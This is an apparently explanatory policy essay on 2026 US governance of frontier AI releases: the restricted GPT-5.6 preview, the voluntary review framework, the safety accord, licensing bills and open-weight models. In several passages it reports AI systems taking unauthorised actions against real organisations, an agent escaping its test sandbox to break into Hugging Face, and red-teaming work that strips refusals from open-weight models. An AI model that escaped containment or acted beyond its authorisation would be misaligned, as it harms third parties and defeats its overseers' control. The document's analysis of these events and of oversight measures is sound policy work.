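GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and Sol was the most capable. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, which wanted OpenAI to begin the release with a small group of approved partners. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

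OpenAI itself judged the model less dangerous than that comparison suggests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol did not reach the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's voluntary safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and added a system that pauses a suspicious answer while a larger model reviews the conversation.

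The announcement attributes the limited preview to the government's request and to the fact that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned only the request in a post at the time. He called the preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Without the request, the public would probably have had GPT-5.6 in June.

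*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers for access, and officials gave feedback. OpenAI's announcement says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, whereas Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. Nobody published the criteria. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners, but accepted the preview as the quickest route to a wide release.

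### "Green light" or no permission?

During the 13-day preview, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Two days after the Axios report, anyone could use the model (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026).

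The official's statement was legally correct, since OpenAI would have broken no rule by launching in June, but it is hard to accept as a description of what happened. OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request, submitted its customer list and waited for the testing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had discussed the model with Altman two days before the preview, and according to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

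It's much less clear what the delay achieved. Axios' account of the launch doesn't mention any flaw CAISI found or any change it asked for. Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the model's main hacking safeguards switched off and caught it taking two unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. A benchmark of hacking skill might not reveal that problem, because it measures what a model can do rather than whether the model stays within its instructions.

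In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the lists of partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises the report and links the change to Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House again replied that it does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

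The order mentions only collaboration in choosing partners, so a government veto would go beyond its text. Anthropic's October access rules support a narrower version of the story, because they describe joint review with the government only at the highest of the three levels.

### A framework for participants only

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that officials went through the final version with a larger group the day after the announcement. The White House would not disclose the contents, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

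The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. The White House didn't claim that the framework was classified, but an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or were briefed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national-security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk". The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. A mixed group of officials, rather than one agency, will run the reviews.

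Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, so that reviewers can test something close to the real product, including its safeguards. But by then the developer has finished most of the training and may have used the model internally for months. The attack on Hugging Face in July came from experimental OpenAI models under test, and this kind of review would not have examined them in time.

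One reported provision might restrict internal deployment. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a developer that volunteers for review would accept a limit that no American statute imposes. But the word could also refer to government employees, and outsiders cannot check without the document.

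Smaller developers complain that they haven't seen the rules and that a few large competitors helped shape them. Those working with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's endorsement. Being left out spares them a delay, but a company that sells to hospitals or banks could reasonably worry about rivals claiming that the NSA has looked at their products.

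OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released stronger models in October and November, including GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Because the designations are classified and the procedure is unpublished, the public can learn whether the government reviewed any of these models, and with what result, only if a company or an official discloses it.

### The September accord

By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The June order did little to address such break-ins. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting on the framework, did not sign.

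Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the accord's four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
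3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees repairs.

This is broader than the June order because it covers biology and chemistry and begins during training. But none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The auditor judges whether the controls work, and the company decides whether to release the model.

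Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. A signer could unintentionally make part of it enforceable under California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its published framework. If OpenAI wrote the outside audit into its framework and then skipped it, California could seek a penalty.

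The accord had no dates. In October the administration's new AI task force began work on a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It met the signers on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on these deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

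| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an outside auditor, and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last of these is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a signer could meet every deadline even if no audit had been completed. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring yearly audits.

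### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government already exercises the equivalent of a licensing power. He says it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets the model early and when the public can have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat behind every later request, and therefore considers the programme voluntary in name only.

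The GPT-5.6 case supports him on early access and timing, but much less on standards, because nobody has identified a test that the model had to pass. His explanation of OpenAI's motives is also too confident. He is certain that the company had noted what happened to Anthropic, and it very likely had. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on this release since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of an order can't be the whole reason it cooperated.

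Similar criticism has come from people with different politics. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the arrangement as an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it "de facto licensing" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything Biden had done.

The administration's answer relies on the disclaimer in section 3, which provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing. The White House official overstated the disclaimer in describing it as a bar on any mandatory federal licensing, because it does not limit powers that come from elsewhere. Section 5 preserves the legal authority of every department, including Commerce's power over exports. It also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt coerced could not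 sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but it fits the whole system less well, because a true licence requirement binds every developer and this review is voluntary. A developer that distrusts the government, or knows its model would do badly, can decline to take part.

### What a developer risks by refusing

The order contains no penalty for declining a review. Suppose Dogwood trains a model that hacks as well as Mythos and announces that it will launch the model on Monday without showing it to anyone first. Dogwood would commit no offence, but it would risk action by officials under other laws.

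Export controls are the most serious. Wilson Sonsini considers any model that the NSA designates as a covered frontier model a strong candidate for export controls, so the voluntary review could identify which models to control. Officials say the June order followed a refusal by Anthropic. If Dogwood received a similar order, it would have to take its model offline before arguing about the law.

The two summer cases show why a company would cooperate. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers for 13 days and then launched it, while Anthropic had no Fable 5 customers for 19 days. A developer that expected to choose between these outcomes would accept the preview even if its lawyers were confident of winning in court.

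The government has other means of pressure. Wilson Sonsini notes that the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to demand information from AI developers. Federal agencies can also stop buying from a company, as the Pentagon did when it blacklisted Anthropic. Under the order, officials are also to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so a developer outside the programme might not reach those customers.

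None of these consequences is certain to follow a refusal. The Commerce Department has not publicly repeated the June order, and a court might well rule against a second one. A developer with good lawyers and little federal business could decide to risk refusing. This is a weakness in a safety measure, because the companies most willing to defy officials may not have the safest models.

### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

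The best argument for an informal review is that officials could use it right away. Congress had passed no law on releases when GPT-5.6 was ready, and officials restricted the model within days, before they had finished their own framework. They could also lift the restriction as soon as they were satisfied. A statutory agency would have needed staff and rules, and would probably have taken a year or more to set up.

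Some of the secrecy is also justified. If the NSA published its test tasks, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which kinds of flaw the agency considers most valuable. Reviewers with access to classified information may also know that a bug which looks minor to a company affects a weapons system, which they cannot explain publicly.

But these reasons apply to the benchmark and the detailed findings, not the procedure. The government could publish who conducts a review, how long it may take, what kinds of ability count and how a company can object, without revealing any tests. It could also announce afterwards that it had reviewed a model. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public, which doesn't work if only technology companies know the rules.

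The lack of published criteria leaves room for favouritism. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other, or delaying one company's release while allowing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. Timing could explain why officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently in June, since Fable 5 was already on sale when they became worried about it, while OpenAI had shown them GPT-5.6 in advance. It is also possible that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced them, and the government has published nothing that would show whether it did.

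An informal request is also very hard to challenge in court. Legion, the legal software company that sued over Fable 5, had an order to contest. OpenAI agreed to its preview, so it had no government decision to appeal. A security firm that wanted GPT-5.6 in June but didn't get it would have found it even harder to sue, because OpenAI could have pointed to the government's feedback and the government could have said that OpenAI made the decision.

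## Bills in the US Congress to approve or block model releases

Three proposals in Congress would replace the government's informal review of new models with a statute. They are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are drafting. Each would give officials explicit power to block a dangerous model, but only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models. None had become law by early December 2026.

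### One regulator, used in three ways

All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bills differ on who tests models and what a model needs before release.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Summary published 19 November | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
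| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Needed before release | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Approval | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |
| Power to stop a model | Government may block it | Government may withhold approval | Commerce Secretary may block it, and may issue emergency orders |
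| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But unlike the current review, a licensing law would also bind developers that refused to take part.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of these bills. Its evaluators would test a model both before the developer deployed it internally and before its public release. The regulator could also require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on what goes into developing them, and could require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers are enough to ban fully automated AI research, in which models would develop their successors without people. No other bill directly addresses such research.

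The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Suppose Dogwood, the developer in the earlier examples, sells an AI agent to a bank, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network while carrying out a routine task. Under ordinary negligence law, the supplier would have to show that Dogwood had been careless. If the final text of the SAFE AI Act doesn't require proof of carelessness, the supplier would have to prove only the agent's actions and the resulting losses.

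The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties, incident reporting and due process for developers. The emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 about eleven weeks apart on average, and at that pace it would release seven more versions before the main rules applied. Some delay is unavoidable, because the regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards. In the EU, the Commission's powers over models started two years after the AI Act entered into force.

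### A failed test two weeks before launch

Suppose Dogwood plans to launch a model on 15 March. On 1 March, testers find that it can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus and that its safeguards don't prevent this. Assume that whichever bill Congress has passed is fully in force.

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organisation would check the model. The result is alarming, but there is no binding federal standard that the model could fail. Officials can still block the launch if they learn of the result and act within two weeks. If they do nothing, federal law probably leaves the decision to Dogwood. California's SB 53 would still require Dogwood to follow its own published framework, which may or may not forbid the release.

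Under the MONITOR Act, Dogwood cannot release the model on 15 March unless the government has approved it, and the failed test gives officials a good reason to refuse. Dogwood has to fix the safeguards, have the model tested again and wait for a decision. If the fix takes a week and the decision takes two months, the public gets the model in May.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators might have found the problem much earlier. If Dogwood's engineers had wanted to start using the model in December, the evaluators would have tested it then. They could still find the problem late, for example if Dogwood retrained the model in February. In that case the Commerce Secretary could block the release, and Dogwood might have to restrict its own use of the model too.

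For the first 18 months after the SAFE AI Act passed, only the emergency power would be available. A model that teaches novices to grow a virus and is two weeks from public launch would probably qualify as a serious and immediate danger, but a model with a less clear result might not. Suppose expert reviewers are evenly split on whether a model gives novices significant help, much as Anthropic couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview had crossed its lower biological threshold. The MONITOR Act would hold that model back until an official is satisfied, while the FRONTIER Act would allow its release unless an official is worried enough to intervene.

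### When officials don't answer

Any law that sets up a review has to settle what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Companies planning a large merger in the United States notify the government and normally wait 30 days, then may complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or go to court. A new medicine, by contrast, stays off the market until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency is late.

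Under an approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's, a developer could not release a model until the government approved it, as with medicines, unless Congress added a clause that treats a late answer as consent. The other two bills create a power to block, which works more like merger review because the release can go ahead if nobody uses the power. The SAFE AI Act would still require the developer to meet the government's standards even if the Secretary did nothing.

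Approving a model automatically when the agency misses its deadline will let a dangerous model through if the agency is overloaded. Blocking the model until the agency decides will delay harmless releases and give officials little reason to hurry. Congress could instead make the default depend on the test results, so that a model that had passed could launch when the deadline expired and one that had failed could not, and officials would spend their time on the difficult cases.

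Developers will also want to know how to appeal. US administrative law normally lets a company ask a court to cancel an arbitrary decision, or to order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay. The new regulator would have to follow these rules unless Congress exempted it, as it has exempted most export-control decisions. But a lawsuit can easily take longer than a model stays competitive. A quick internal appeal, with written reasons and a second group of technical reviewers, would be more useful to a developer two weeks from launch.

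### The July version of the FRONTIER Act

Trahan first introduced the FRONTIER Act with Republican Representative Jay Obernolte on 23 July 2026. It came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that preceded it by seven weeks according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

The July bill, H.R. 9925, relied on two kinds of outside check. Verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether each very large developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. An auditor would certify that each large developer was following its own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this division of work because the private specialists could update their methods as the technology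 changed, while the department would intervene only against an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53, by contrast, does not require an outsider to judge whether a framework is good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined "acceptable" risk mitigation in an unusual way, as precautions adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This principle is reasonable but very hard to apply to rare disasters. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but might also enable a pandemic that killed ten million people. At $10 million per death, roughly the value US agencies use, the pandemic would cost $100 trillion.

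| Chance that the model enables the pandemic | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $50 billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $50 billion | Yes |

A tenfold difference in the estimated chance reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event that precisely. A developer that wanted to release the model could honestly choose the lower estimate.

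The July bill also covered some modified models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and any later "substantial modification". Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and another, Birch, adds 2×10²⁵. The total of 1.1×10²⁶ makes the modified model a frontier model, although the original wasn't one and Birch did less than a fifth of the computing. SB 1047 would not have counted the original training. But a small model would stay under the July threshold if a modification only removed its refusals and used little compute, as would a model trained with the efficient methods that Kaplan described.

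### Shutdown orders and compulsory testing

On the day Trahan and Obernolte introduced their bill, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be technically able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

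This bill would do little in the example of the failed test, because Dogwood's model isn't out of control and Dogwood can leave it switched off. It would matter more if the model started attacking computer networks after launch, when customers' products depended on it. A developer that has practised a partial shutdown can cut off the dangerous function first and keep hospitals' systems running. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

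Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would put the testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear weapons laboratories. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would pay at least $1 million a day if it did. Dogwood's annual revenue of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day, so a very profitable launch might cover the minimum penalty.

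However, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a developer to take part in the programme, not to pass the tests. Dogwood could hand over everything the department requested, fail the bioweapons test and still launch on 15 March. Officials would at least know about the danger, and could warn Congress or use some other power. The newer bills give the regulator its own power to act on the test results.

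In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced another bill, the Secure AI Development Act, to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that he introduced it on the same day OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's own draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft set its threshold for harm at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, which is almost the same as California's definition of catastrophic risk.

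An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposal in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an AFP report carried by New Vision, saying it would require developers to test their most powerful models, disclose the findings publicly, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain a robust security programme. Compulsory outside evaluation would improve on SB 53, which requires a developer only to describe how it uses outside evaluators. A national law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause partly because they had no such duty.

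Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Although the US has no licensing law, officials took Fable 5 offline in June with an export-control letter, and a new statute could narrow such powers. Hashim also fears that a weak law would use up the political interest in AI safety, so that Congress wouldn't return to the subject for years.

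This criticism is awkward for Anthropic, which had said on the night of the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. The company may have thought a modest bill had a better chance of passing. But within seven weeks, members of Congress had put forward three proposals with explicit powers to block a model, so the company had probably asked for too little.

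The threshold is too high for incident reporting, because officials need to hear about small failures before there is a large one. California says the attack on Hugging Face fell below the similar threshold in its law. A threshold this high does suit a rule that forbids releases, because a ban should be reserved for the worst risks.

### The argument for licensing

The case for making developers get permission depends on four premises:

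1. A released model can cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Liability comes too late to prevent that harm.
3. Tests before release can detect the danger.
4. Officials can judge the tests well enough to decide.

The clearest examples of irreversible harm are biological. If a model helps someone release a contagious virus, switching the model off the next day won't stop the virus. But most harm from AI models, such as bad advice or ordinary fraud, is the kind that courts and regulators already deal with afterwards. Delaying a model's release can also do irreversible harm, because a hospital that would have used the model to find a security flaw in March may lose its patients' records in April. A 90-day review of Fable 5.1 would still have been under way when Fable 5.2 was ready. Licensing is therefore much easier to defend for a few specific dangers than for everything a frontier model might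 do.

Critics of relying on liability object that courts compensate victims only after the harm, and that no developer could pay for a pandemic that cost $100 trillion. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. Opponents of licensing reply that the threat of a lawsuit deters companies before any harm occurs, because managers and insurers can anticipate it, which is true for accidents where the company could pay the damages.

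Congress can combine licensing with liability, as the SAFE AI Act would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed framework for release decisions, argues that the other duties would get their consequences from liability for severe harms, with no blanket protection for developers. A licensing law could accidentally weaken that liability if courts treated the government's approval as proof that the developer had been careful, so Congress should state in the law that approval is not proof of care.

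Tests are better at showing that a danger exists than that it doesn't, so regulators who rely on them to license models will block some dangerous models and approve others. Supporters of licensing can fairly point out that aircraft certification is also imperfect, but aviation regulators have decades of crashes from which to learn which tests matter. Getting the same kind of evidence about engineered viruses would require disasters that everyone wants to avoid. Approvals should therefore be easy to withdraw when new evidence appears, at least for models on the developer's own servers.

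Officials' ability to judge the results depends mostly on staff and money. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of a release requirement is limited by the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which would have to keep up with every frontier release. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a team that finds weaknesses a developer missed. Such a team may be small when its legal powers begin, as with the European Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 people in July.

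Private verifiers would help with the shortage of staff. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues for a "competitive market" of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, a lenient verifier may attract more customers than a strict one, and catastrophes are too rare for anyone to discover quickly which verifiers are lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers and thinks that government testing could be faster and more independent. For so few companies, the SAFE AI Act's choice of government evaluators looks better than a new industry of verifiers.

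### Large firms and political favourites

Licensing could also protect the companies it is meant to control. If a full review costs $10 million, Dogwood would spend 0.5 percent of its annual revenue on it, while Elm, the start-up that distilled its model for $8 million, would spend more on the review than on the model. Large developers also employ many of the people who understand the tests, so the regulator will hire from them and ask their advice.

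The July FRONTIER Act reduced this problem by setting duties according to a developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that not every developer should face the same regulation. This approach works as long as only large companies can build dangerous models. If Elm can copy a dangerous ability for $8 million, a size-based exemption would cover a dangerous model. The government could instead pay for the tests, which would cost very little compared with what developers spend on training.

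The most serious objection is that an official who can refuse a licence can use that power politically, by delaying a company that criticises the president or favouring one for its campaign donations. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The department shut down Fable 5 by letter in June without publishing its reasons.

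Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues from the same history that vetting should be mandatory, because a safety system will fail without predictability and equal treatment. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators asked the administration which officials decide on restrictions and which legal powers they intend to use.

Third Way is right that refusing to pass a law won't keep politics out of release decisions, because officials already make them. A statute can require published criteria, written reasons and an appeal, none of which OpenAI or Anthropic had in June. But it would also give every later administration more power than the government has today, since a company can currently decline a voluntary review. A licensing law without those protections would be worse than no law, but one that included them and covered only a few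 catastrophic dangers would improve on the present arrangement.

### Models that nobody has released

Rules that depend on a public release can also miss harm that models cause during testing. In summer 2026, models under test broke into outside organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, an agent using two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, escaped the test's sandbox and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press.

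A rule about release doesn't apply to a prototype that a company tests internally without making it available to customers. Unlike most products, an AI agent can do harm from inside the company if it has tools, a network connection and a task to pursue. Testers also often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so it has fewer restraints before release than after.

Internal models may also be more capable than any on sale. A developer facing a long review before release could keep its best model in-house and use it to write software or design the next model. Requiring a license for release makes this more attractive, because the developer can get much of the model's value without permission.

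The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has this gap because it defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The SAFE AI Act goes much further towards closing it by having evaluators test a model before internal deployment. But such testing might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. A rule for the testing stage has to cover how the developer contains the model: whether the test machines can reach the internet, who watches the agents, and how fast someone can stop them. Evaluators working inside the company could check all of this before a dangerous experiment began.

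Emergency orders could help once something had gone wrong. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even in internal use. But officials have to know which developer to order. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI announced five days later that it was responsible. An official with the power to order a shutdown would have spent those days looking for the right company. The law should therefore require developers to keep records of what their agents do and to report an escape quickly, even if nobody has been hurt.

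Rules on internal use also have drawbacks. Training produces a long series of versions, and a developer may try several in a week, so research would slow down a great deal if each needed a government test before an engineer could use it. Congress could require a full evaluation only when a developer first gives a new model to many of its staff or lets it work on its own for long periods, and apply the containment rules before that point. Government evaluators would also see valuable secrets, so companies would be right to insist on strict rules about where evaluators could work afterwards.

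### A federal floor or a ceiling

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents this. Most federal proposals from earlier in 2026 included some form of ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping override of state laws. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to new state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to this narrower override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

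In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By contrast, none of the three main proposals of December would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, wants to leave room for her state's safeguards.

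If Congress passed one of these bills, New York could restore the broader definition of a safety incident that its legislators gave up in 2026. Under the July FRONTIER Act, developers would probably have argued that federal law blocked that change. California could go further and adopt a release ban like SB 1047's, so a model with federal approval might still be illegal to release in the most populous state.

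Developers understandably dislike the prospect of differing state laws, since California's legislature could in effect set policy for Texas. Obernolte and Franklin wanted uniform national standards to avoid such a patchwork. Congress's slowness in updating technology laws weakens their argument. State laws are a useful protection if a federal regulator is short of staff or unwilling to act, and Congress could still override a particular state rule that caused serious problems.

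The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Democrats will control Congress from January, but to enact a bill they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

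## Open-weight models: restrictions where copies cannot be recalled

The bills before Congress would let officials block a dangerous model or order its developer to suspend it. Such an order works only while the developer controls every copy. A restriction on an open-weight model must therefore take effect before the weights are published, or apply to the companies that host them and the people who use them. Much also depends on China, whose developers lead in open-weight models. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale.

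### What the developer gives up

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Anyone with the weights and some skill can also remove the refusals the developer trained into it. When OpenAI tried this on one of its own models, the refusal rate fell to nearly zero and the model did as well as before on general tests.

Some recent open models refuse few dangerous requests to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a series of hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64 to 100 percent of simulated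 attempts but failed against Anthropic's models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's testers also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits. Stronger refusals would have stopped casual misuse of these models, but not misuse by anyone able to retrain them.

A government could regulate the companies that distribute or run open-weight models. A download site such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, but anyone who already has the weights can upload them elsewhere. Cloud companies that run open models for customers are a better target, because the largest models need dozens of specialised chips and few people own that many. These companies could filter requests and close accounts, as developers of closed models do.

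Providers seem to do little of this at present. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on the Firefox browser without triggering a safeguard at any provider, including Z.ai. Stricter duties on providers would hinder poorly funded attackers, but not an intelligence service with its own chips. They would also become less effective as more capable models can run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for such hardware match the frontier's performance within a year.

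### OpenAI plays the attacker

In August 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers usually test a model as they built it, so they learn little about what others could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release, and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

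OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least $1 million of computing power but could not train the company's open-weight model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they removed the model's refusals and then trained two versions further, one on biology tasks with a web browser and the other on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. OpenAI never published either version.

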